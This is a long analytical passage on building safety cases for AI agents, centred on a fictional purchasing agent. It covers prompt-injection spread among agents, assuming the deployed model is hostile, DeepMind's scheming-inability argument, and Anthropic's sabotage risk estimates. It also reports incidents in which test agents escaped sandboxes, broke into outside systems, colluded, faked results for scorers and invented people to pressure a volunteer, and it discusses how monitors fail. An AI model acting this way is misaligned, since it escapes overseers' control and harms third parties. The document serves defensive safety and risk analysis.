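| Harm the agent passes on | The agent writes to at most 10 new recipients a day | The mail software |
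| Harm within the group | No injection spreads among the suppliers' agents | How every other agent behaves |

The payment and message limits hold whatever the rest of the group does, so the allowed set for those claims can include any joint behavior, even collusion. The claim about spread can only be conditional. Outbreaks stay small if every agent reaches at most 10 others while compromised and converts at most 6% of them. The firm can't make its suppliers meet that condition, and if only its own agent has the message limit, an outbreak can continue among the others.

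*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the stability of groups of agents and resistance to attack as separate principles of agent safety. Casper and Mindermann argue that measures for single agents can't fully cover failures that arise when agents interact. Developers should therefore analyze how errors spread and build up, and deployers should test agents together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

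The opposing view is that limits on each agent are enough, because a spending limit works even when nobody can list everything a large group might do. A cap on orders at 120% of the firm's needs would have stopped the runaway orders at 126 boxes, even if nobody had foreseen the shortage. Several of the measures Casper and Mindermann collect are limits of this kind, such as caps on how far an agent may delegate work and how much damage one failure may do.

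This view is persuasive for harm to the firm itself. For harm to others, someone still has to analyze the group of agents to set the limits. From inside one firm, a cap of 20 recipients looks about as cautious as a cap of 10, but at a 6% conversion rate only the cap of 10 stops an outbreak from growing. Losses also add up across firms that use the same agent. With a $20,000 limit at each of 1,000 firms, one attack could still take $20 million a month. And no spending or message limit prevents an outsider from splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and giving one to each of several agents.

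The operator of a marketplace is better placed to argue that the group of agents is safe, because it can see traffic between agents, impose the same limits on all of them and suspend those that spread an attack. But companies may not want to share enough about their agents for others to test them together, as Casper and Mindermann also note. Ordinary email has no such operator, so a safety case for an agent that uses email should list the spread of attacks among other firms' agents as a residual doubt. It should also state how quickly the firm can disconnect its own agent if an attack starts to spread.

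## When the deployed agent itself may be the adversary

The firm may need to disconnect its purchasing agent even if no outsider has attacked it, because the agent itself may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. For example, if training rewarded the agent for every order recorded as complete, it might have learned to falsify delivery records.

The safety claim so far has been ∃π ∀b ∈ B: no failure, where the developer chooses the agent's policy π and the other agents choose b. But the developer doesn't write π. Training produces it, and tests reveal only what the agent did during the tests. A developer who doubts the agent can make a different claim:

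∃s ∀π ∈ Π ∀b ∈ B: no failure occurs when π meets b under s.

Here s stands for the safeguards around the agent, such as the payment limit and the employee who approves large orders. Π (capital pi) is the set of policies the agent might have. The developer chooses only s, which has to prevent failure whichever of these policies the agent has.

If Π contains everything the agent can do, the safety case treats the agent as a full adversary. In AI control research, a red team plays a model that tries to defeat its safeguards. Google DeepMind has instead argued that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm in secret, whatever its aims, and Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to attempt harm at all.

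### DeepMind's argument from inability

DeepMind published its safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) breaks the argument into two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in.
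- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supports the claim about what harm requires with published literature and its own threat analysis, and the claim about Gemini with tests on stand-in tasks. The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model's aims. It works if the model lacks either of the two abilities, provided that harm requires both. If a model could do severe damage without much stealth, showing that Gemini is bad at stealth would prove little.

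Barrett and five other reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, but found defeaters for the claim that harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind requires such a high level of stealth because, it argues, people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled. It labels its evidence for this as threat modeling and examples, but the reviewers found no worked examples, only an analogy with human employees. They also concluded that the works DeepMind cites on situational awareness show at most that the ability comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a model needs some basic level of it to cause severe harm.

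The scope of the case is also unclear. It doesn't define severe harm or specify whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a research team or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, but the reviewers point out that developers are working to improve some of them because they make a model more useful. A case of this type therefore has to specify what observation would show that it no longer holds.

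### Large losses without an adversary

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both events began with a change that somebody had the authority to make and that ordinary controls failed to stop, and neither involved an adversary.

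The CrowdStrike outage is a stronger example than Knight Capital. The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. DeepMind could also reply that its case concerns deliberate sabotage, not accidents, but its conclusion would then be much narrower than "no severe harm". And if one bad change can do this much damage by accident, it is hard to see why a misaligned model with the same access would need exceptional stealth.

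The reviewers conclude that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm. A safety team that focuses on scheming can overlook honest mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent places 5,000 orders a year, averaging $48, and gets one in 200 wrong. Those 25 mistakes cost the firm up to $1,200 a year. Suppose the firm also estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent is hostile. With a limit of $20,000 a month, a hostile agent could take at most $240,000 in a year, so the expected loss is at most $240. If the firm spent its whole safety budget on the hostile agent, it would neglect the larger expected loss from mistakes.

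Without the limit, the order could reverse, because a hostile agent can wait until its action would do the most damage, and an ordinary mistake is unlikely to happen at that moment.

### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic's reports assess how likely a model is to be misaligned. In the first, a trial run from October 2025 titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models.

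The main concern in these reports is Anthropic's own use of its models. A model that writes much of a company's code and helps with its safety research could tamper with either, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The February report makes four claims about Opus 4.6:

- Experience with earlier models and with the training process gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests of the model's behavior found no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently.
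- The model couldn't have undermined those tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason without showing its reasoning, and limited ability to carry out long tasks.

By April, Anthropic could no longer rely on Mythos Preview being too weak for the work. It says the model may be capable of every task in its list of dangerous scenarios, given enough computing, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The April report therefore rests on two estimates, one of the chance that the model attempts something harmful and one of the chance that the attempt succeeds:

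P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted).

A safety case that assumes a hostile model sets P(attempt) to 1 and has to get all its safety from the other factor.

The February report's scenarios also included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The April report excludes honest mistakes, though it still covers harm that a model causes as a side effect of misbehavior. This is reasonable if another document covers honest mistakes, but a reader who sees only "very low risk" may not realize that the assessment leaves out accidents like Knight Capital's.

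Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covers events up to July 15, and that the trust with the power to request an outside review of the report had not requested one. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic is keeping a more capable model internal because of increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity.

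### The claim that supports the others

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the April report, Anthropic argues that if earlier models had consistently pursued hostile aims, people would have seen warning signs, because the models couldn't have hidden those aims across so many uses. Good results on alignment tests are reassuring only if the model can't fake them. Monitoring also works better against a model that is bad at hiding what it does.

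A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a developer starts with a 1% chance that a new model has hostile aims, and a harmless model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a hostile model is bad at hiding and passes only 5% of the time, the chance of hostile aims after a pass is

0.01 × 0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.05%.

If a hostile model hides well enough to pass the tests 95% of the time, as a harmless model does, then the chance that the model is hostile stays at 1% after a pass, and the developer has learned nothing from the tests.

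Anthropic tested covert capabilities directly. In one test, the model had to carry out a secret second task alongside an ordinary one without giving itself away. When models wrote out long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In another test, neither Mythos Preview nor other recent models could reliably keep a password secret in long conversations.

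These results suggest that Mythos Preview is still poor at hiding things, but Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. None of the tests matches the tasks in Anthropic's dangerous scenarios. The model can probably tell that it is being tested, and Anthropic can't rule out that it did badly on purpose. A technical error also gave the scoring software access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which may have affected how well the model keeps secrets.

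METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about Opus 4.6 in March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds several of the supporting claims weak. It gives weight to the weeks of public use without a major incident. However, public use is more likely to expose a model that misbehaves often than one that waits. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle decide it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for months. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6 because their covert capabilities are limited. So the evidence from public use depends partly on that same claim.

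METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development is very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the section does not adequately support that claim. METR kept this conclusion when it updated the review.

### Break-ins during tests

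In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under test had targeted outside systems or people. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could attack computers.

OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after other agents encouraged them. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how an automatic scorer would grade them. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the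 agents discussed. The agents believed the scorer applied a check that OpenAI had never built, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". An internal team had seen some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the company's incident response leaders didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier that took a rare combination of events, but also says organizations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction.

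The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor meant that they did. Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

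In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It now says the models showed two kinds of misalignment. They reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless, willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

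AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

| Tester | Assumption that failed | What the tester concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test environment would keep agents off the internet and apart from one another | Use several independent safeguards, and train models to stop when a task is impossible |
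| Anthropic | The tests had no internet access, and audits before release would reveal serious misalignment | Secure the tests, but also train models to behave well when other safeguards fail |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet only to get the tools they needed | Limit in advance what a model can do if it goes beyond its task |

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January, but nobody found it until August. When METR gave weight in March to the absence of major incidents in public use, nobody had yet read the Anthropic test records that contained this one. The incident shows that a model can break into real systems without hiding anything and still go unnoticed for months. It doesn't refute DeepMind's claim that severe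 harm needs stealth, because the harm was far below any threshold for "severe".

OpenAI's agents mostly tried to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. On either account, a safety case can't assume that only hostile models will falsify evidence.

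The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Assuming hostility or estimating it

A safety case that assumes a hostile model needs no evidence about the model's aims. Its safeguards also work against models that are only reckless, since containment strong enough for a hostile agent would also have stopped agents that were trying to pass a test. The best objection is that nobody can be sure the containment is strong enough. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the incident, and the agents still got out through unknown flaws. A red team may miss flaws that a more capable model would find, and models keep improving.

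A developer can partly answer this objection by placing the safeguard out of the agent's reach. If the firm's bank enforces the $20,000 limit, the purchasing agent would have to defeat the bank's security as well as the firm's. An AI company has fewer such options when its models write and maintain much of the software that is supposed to contain them.

Estimating the chance that a model is hostile lets a developer use it for work that would be impractical if every action were treated as suspect. It also directs effort toward failures that seem likely. The strongest objection is that most of the evidence comes from the model's own behavior, which a capable hostile model could control. Anthropic replies that it draws on several sources, including training records and some study of the model's internal workings. Those sources help, but Anthropic describes the study of internal workings as limited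 and says some forms of misalignment may leave no trace in the training records it monitors.

A developer can also estimate an agent's hostility correctly and still underestimate the danger it poses. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, but did not think this significantly raised the risk. Anthropic later said the break-ins had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known failings can be. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still very frequent.

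Developers can combine the strategies, as Anthropic does when it multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance of success. The multiplication is safe only if the two estimates don't fail together. Take the earlier example, and suppose there is one chance in ten that the model is good at hiding. If it is, the chance of hostile aims is 1%, and a hostile model succeeds half the time. If it isn't, the figures are 0.05% and 1%. Averaged separately, the chance of hostile aims is about 0.15% and the chance of success is 5.9%, which multiply to about 0.009%. But the actual chance of harm is

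0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05%,

about six times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the model is good at hiding, because then the tests and the monitoring are both weak.

The purchasing firm can't make these estimates itself, because it didn't train the model and can't inspect the training records. It can't use Anthropic's estimates either, because the April report leaves out dangers from use by outside customers, few of whom had access to Mythos Preview. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tried using DeepMind's inability case as part of a safety case for a fictional robotics company. It found that customers would benefit from safety cases written for the model as a component, but developers don't currently supply them. Until they do, the firm has little basis for estimating how likely its agent is to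 have harmful aims, so its safety case must rest mainly on limits that hold whatever the agent's aims are.

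## Arguments for choosing one assumption over another

The purchasing firm knows more about its suppliers, employees and rivals than about its own agent's aims, so its assumptions about them may not need to be as strict. It has four options: assume the worst of everyone, plan only for what it can reasonably foresee, weigh each behavior by its probability, or make a different assumption for each claim.

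### Always assume the worst case

The argument has three premises:

1. Any other agent might turn hostile, and the developer can't tell in advance which ones will.
2. A hostile agent that searches for a weakness can find one that ordinary use would never reveal.
3. An agent that is safe in the worst case is also safe in every milder case.

The developer should therefore treat every other agent as an adversary.

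One argument against treating every party as an adversary is that few of them are. A catalog service, for example, gains nothing by sending false part numbers. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) reports the criticism that game theory leads to expensive protection because it assumes the most damaging opponent, when real ones are often "not so ruthless or so calculating". But even an honest supplier can become dangerous, because a fraudster who takes over its mailbox gains the trust the supplier has earned.

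The attackers trained to beat Go programs found hidden weaknesses, but they used far more computing than most fraudsters can afford. A fraudster who tries a thousand emails may find nothing. This difficulty protects the firm only until someone publishes a working attack, which others can copy for almost nothing.

An agent that is safe in the worst case is also safe in milder ones, but designing for the worst case may make it bad at its ordinary work. An agent that phones to confirm every invoice will miss delivery dates, and people may learn to exploit one that always gives way. Supporters of the worst-case assumption can reply that some protections barely interfere with ordinary work. For example, a spending limit enforced by the bank holds against everyone and rarely blocks an honest order. No such limit exists for negotiation, where the agent has to say something about price to get a deal.

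### Assume what is reasonably foreseeable

The IEEE 2846 standard for automated driving takes this more lenient view. Its premises are:

1. No agent can do useful work and also be safe against everything others might do.
2. Developers can find out which behavior is reasonably foreseeable.
3. Someone else is responsible for the rest.

The spending limit does not ensure fair prices or keep secret the highest price the firm will pay, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that no useful agent can be safe against everything.

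A firm's records of past fraud are a weak guide to which attacks are foreseeable, because fraudsters who wrote to human buyers had no reason to send prompt injections. However, a developer can foresee an attack that nobody has yet used against the firm if researchers have published it. More attacks become foreseeable as researchers publish them, so the safety case needs regular review.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that a developer can claim less by restricting the conditions in which a system operates, provided the system can reliably detect when it has left them. A car may be able to detect snow, but the purchasing agent can't always detect that a well-written invoice comes from a fraudster. The developer can still exclude such behavior if the safety case states who will deal with it, although making someone else responsible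 for the behavior doesn't prevent it.

### Weigh behaviors by probability

A developer could instead cover every behavior but give the likely ones more weight. This argument also has three premises:

1. Safety budgets are limited, so developers should spend money where it prevents the most harm.
2. Developers can estimate how often other agents will try to cause each kind of harm.
3. The estimates remain valid after the developer acts on them.

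Suppose a safeguard costs $0.50 per task and stops 90% of attacks that would each cost the firm $20,000. It saves $18,000 per attack on average. If q is the share of tasks that someone attacks, the safeguard pays for itself when

18,000q > 0.50, which means q > 1/36,000.

At 5,000 orders a year, that is about one attack every seven years. A safeguard that costs $50 per task would be worth its cost only if attacks occurred on more than one task in 360.

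This comparison treats one ruinous loss the same as many small losses with the same total. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing $2 million can't make up the loss over the following years. The developer can address this by setting a separate limit on the chance of ruin and using averages only for losses the firm could survive.

The estimates themselves are harder to defend. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, call probabilistic risk analysis impractical for systems built on language models, especially against adversaries who adapt. They recommend starting with measures that need no probabilities, such as several layers of defense, and moving toward estimates as data accumulate. But more data won't be enough to justify the estimates if attackers change their behavior in response to the defense.

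### Why the attack rate isn't constant

Suppose the firm runs the $0.50 safeguard and sees one attack per 50,000 orders. That is below the break-even rate, so the firm removes the safeguard. Fraudsters notice, and the attack rate rises to one per 10,000 orders. The firm now saves $0.50 per order on the safeguard but loses an average of $2 per order to attacks.

The mistake was to use one attack rate for both situations. If q₀ is the rate without the safeguard and q₁ is the rate with it, the safeguard pays when

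20,000q₀ − 2,000q₁ > 0.50.

In this example the left side is $1.96, so the firm should have kept the safeguard.

The simplest explanation for the change is that fraudsters compare gains with costs. In the model in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is worthwhile only if the gain, multiplied by the chance of getting past the defense, exceeds the cost. An attack that would gain $20,000 is worthwhile at any cost below $20,000 if nothing stops it, but only at a cost below $2,000 if the safeguard stops 90% of attempts.

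Attackers can also decide how hard to try. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a flaw. The defender first chooses how fast to find flaws and how fast to repair them after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much to spend on searching. If he spends the amount that is best for him, the chance of a break-in is

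1 − √(mμ/θ), or zero if this is negative.

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds the flaw first, and μ (mu) is the rate of repair after a break-in. The attacker's incentive θ (theta) is what a working attack earns per day, multiplied by how much each dollar he spends searching raises his daily rate of finding the flaw.

Suppose the firm takes 10 days on average to find a flaw and 10 days to repair one after a break-in. A working attack earns $1,000 a day, and an attacker who spends $2,500 on searching would find the flaw in 10 days on average. The attacker then does best to spend $2,500, and he succeeds 50% of the time. If the attack earned $4,000 a day, he would spend $7,500 and succeed 75% of the time, although the defense hasn't changed. If the firm cut both of its times to 5 days, an attacker who could earn only $1,000 a day would no longer find it worthwhile to search.

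Better defense can lead attackers to put in more effort. If the firm had taken 40 days to find flaws instead of 10, the attacker would have spent only $1,875 and still had a 75% chance of breaking in. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) likewise shows that a defender's investment can raise the attacker's incentive to invest. Increased effort by attackers therefore doesn't by itself show that a firm's defense has failed.

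Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. If each day of a break-in costs the firm $2,000, the original defense leaves an expected loss of $10,000, so the firm shouldn't pay $15,000 to deter the attacker completely.

The model has one attacker and one defender, but the same attack may work on many firms. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes planted news stories that mislead AI trading agents. Posting a story costs almost nothing, however many agents read it. A small firm with little to steal may be attacked simply because it uses the same agent as everyone else.

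### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued about whether to give probabilities to attackers who think. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula

risk = P(attack) × P(success if attacked) × consequences.

In 2010, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks, seeing "no fundamental difference" between these probabilities and those for natural hazards or machines. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disagreed. They argued that terrorists can learn about the estimates and do their own research.

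Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. He picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong because he used it. If he instead picks the top attack, the ranking comes true even if the experts drew it up at random.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defense. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The attacker picks whichever is more likely to succeed, and picks A if he learns that both would. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

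| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Split the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who considers only what is known now would predict attack B and defend against it alone. This is the better choice only if the attacker can't learn more. Brown and Cox recommend listing what the attacker might know and choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which here means splitting the defense.

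Data on past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%. Type A has the higher rate only because elite attackers carried out most of those attacks. Both groups of attackers did better with B. Elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and ordinary attackers 10% with B and 5% with A. A defender who blocks A may therefore push both groups toward B, the more effective attack for each.

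Ezell and Collins replied that analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show the alternative would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

Brown and Cox are right about the general claim, but their examples don't show that probabilities are useless. Their method uses the 30% and 60% figures and needs a list of what the attacker could learn. It replaces a guess about what the attacker will do with a guess about what he might know. Guessing what he might know can be safer, because the defender can include several possibilities without deciding which is most likely.

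### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between predicting an attacker's move and assuming the worst one. As Banks and colleagues explain, the analyst models the decision from the attacker's point of view and assigns probabilities to what she doesn't know, such as the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs. A computer then draws many possible attackers at random and finds the best attack for each. This gives a probability for each attack under each defense, and the analyst picks the defense with the best expected outcome.

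The $0.50 safeguard costs $2,500 a year for 5,000 orders. Suppose one fraudster a year considers an attack that is worth $20,000 and would always succeed without the safeguard. The firm thinks his costs are equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $25,000.

| | Chance that he attacks | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | $16,000 |
| Safeguard, if the attack rate stayed the same | 80% | $1,600 |
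| Safeguard, if he responds to it | 8% | $160 |

The answer depends on the assumed costs. If the attacker also has a 50% chance of being able to copy a ready-made attack for free, the chance of an attack on the protected firm rises from 8% to 54%, and the expected loss rises to $1,080. The safeguard is still worth its cost, but it deters him much less.

Critics can object that the analysis never ends, since the firm has to model what the fraudster thinks the firm will do, and so on. Banks and colleagues reply that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, and that the analyst can stop when she has no more information, but they concede that this is still a lot of work. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) adds that the models grow exponentially as the decisions become more complex.

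The method is also closer to game theory than the dispute suggests. Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defense before acting, the method leads to the same decision as the standard game-theoretic solution for players with private information. Many attackers of a deployed agent are in that position because they can test the agent before they attack.

Neither method helps with an attack that nobody has thought of, because such an attack isn't in the model. For harms it couldn't survive, the firm still needs a limit that doesn't depend on predicting the attacker.

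### Use different assumptions for different claims

This leads to the most flexible of the four options, which has these premises:

1. Failures differ in how much harm they do and in who could cause them.
2. The developer can keep the claims separate, so that a lenient assumption in one doesn't weaken another.
3. The developer will choose each assumption for good reasons.

Minor failures may add up to serious harm. One $49 surcharge is trivial, but suppliers could add it to thousands of invoices. The developer should therefore judge harm by the total over the period the claim covers.

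An attack may enter through the part of the system assessed under the most lenient assumption, as a stranger's command could in Google's code repository. The developer should therefore treat anything that part passes to a strictly assessed part as possibly hostile.

A developer who is free to choose the assumptions may be tempted, after its agent fails a test against adversaries, to decide that the claim only needed a passive model. Fixing the assumptions before testing and requiring an outside reviewer to approve any change help prevent this.

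Four questions can guide the choice for each claim:

- Severity: how much harm would a failure do?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the harm, and how soon?
- Access: who can influence whether the failure happens?
- Gain: who would benefit from it?

If a failure would be severe and irreversible, and a hostile person could cause it, the claim needs an adversarial model even if nobody seems to benefit, because motives are hard to know and the harm from misjudging them would be permanent. If the firm can detect and undo the harm easily, a reactive model may be enough. A passive model is suitable when nobody with a reason to interfere can influence the outcome, or when the failure would do little harm and past failure rates predict future ones well.

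These questions can give different answers for the same supplier. The firm may be unable to recover a payment to a false account, so the claim about bank details needs an adversarial model. If the supplier overstates quality, the firm usually gets a refund, so a reactive model and regular inspections may be enough. For ordinary delays, the firm can use the supplier's past record.

What an attacker could gain also helps to set the attacker's budget, since a thief has little reason to spend more than he expects to steal. But *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists political hackers and state-sponsored groups alongside criminals and opportunists. Some of these attackers may not care about profit, so a budget based on what they could steal would be too small.

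### Watching for broken assumptions

An assumption that is true at launch may be false a month later. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes attaching each assumption to the claims that depend on it. When an assumption fails, the operator knows which claims it can no longer rely on and can narrow the agent's authority. Dykstra calls the time it takes to notice a failure "invalidation latency". Auditors can measure it by changing a tool's permissions or cutting off a log and timing the response.

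For example, the purchasing firm might assume that its suppliers together change their bank details no more than twice a month. A separate program counts the requests and, at the third in a month, blocks all account changes and sends every order to an employee.

The program can also watch for milder signs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that is supposed to stay at least one meter from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, something is wrong with the car or its safety case, even if it hasn't hit anyone.

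Noticing a theft quickly isn't enough if the thief can take all the money first. With only a monthly limit, a thief could take all $20,000 within an hour. If the firm adds a daily limit of $1,000 and notices a problem within three days, it loses about $3,000.

The watching program can itself fail in several ways:

- It may stop working, which can look the same as having nothing to report. The payment software should therefore require a recent all-clear signal and stop paying without one. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) also counts checks that give no clear result.
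- It may raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 orders and catches 90% of attacks, and there is one attack a year, only about one alarm in 57 is real. Employees may start to ignore them.
- The attack that fools the agent may fool the program too. Casper and Mindermann say that monitoring must not rely on the agent's own reports. Even with separate systems, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent.
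- An attacker may set it off on purpose. A rival could send fake account changes to stop the firm from buying, so employees have to be able to handle urgent orders themselves.

A fixed monitor also gives attackers time to learn how to avoid it, as *Agentic AI Security* (2025) warns. The last line of defense should therefore work without the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear plants, where a separate shutdown system takes over if the control and limitation systems fail to keep the plant safe. The bank's spending limit can do the same job for the purchasing agent.

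### The purchasing agent's assumptions

The firm can now choose an assumption for each party, including the agent itself.

| Other agent | Assumption | Evidence needed | What would force a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' staff | Reactive, including any deception that might seem profitable | Delivery inspections and refund records | More bad deliveries, or a supplier that no longer gives refunds |
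| Suppliers' AI agents | Adversarial on price, reactive on quality | Negotiation tests against several strong models, some with orders to exploit the buyer | A supplier changes its model, or prices rise above independent cost estimates |
| Anyone who can write to the agent | Adversarial: any text, up to 1,000 messages a month | Proof that the payment software pays only confirmed accounts, and attacks that adapt to the agent | A new published attack, a new tool, or more messages than assumed |
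| Employees | Reactive for ordinary orders; one may be dishonest about bank details | A rule that two people confirm each new account, and tests with planted bad orders | Approvers miss planted orders, or one person can confirm an account alone |
| Rival buyers | Reactive | Simulated shortages in which many buyers use the same agent | A real shortage, or many rivals adopting the agent |
| Payment and catalog services | Passive, with measured error rates | Monthly comparison of orders, fees and bank statements | An unexplained charge or a change in the service |
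| The purchasing agent itself | Adversarial within its permissions | Attempts to exceed the bank's limit and to reach its controls | A new model, a new permission, or access to bank credentials |

The assumptions apply to whoever is actually acting, who may not be the named sender of a message. For example, emails from a supplier's hijacked mailbox belong in the row for anyone who can write to the agent.
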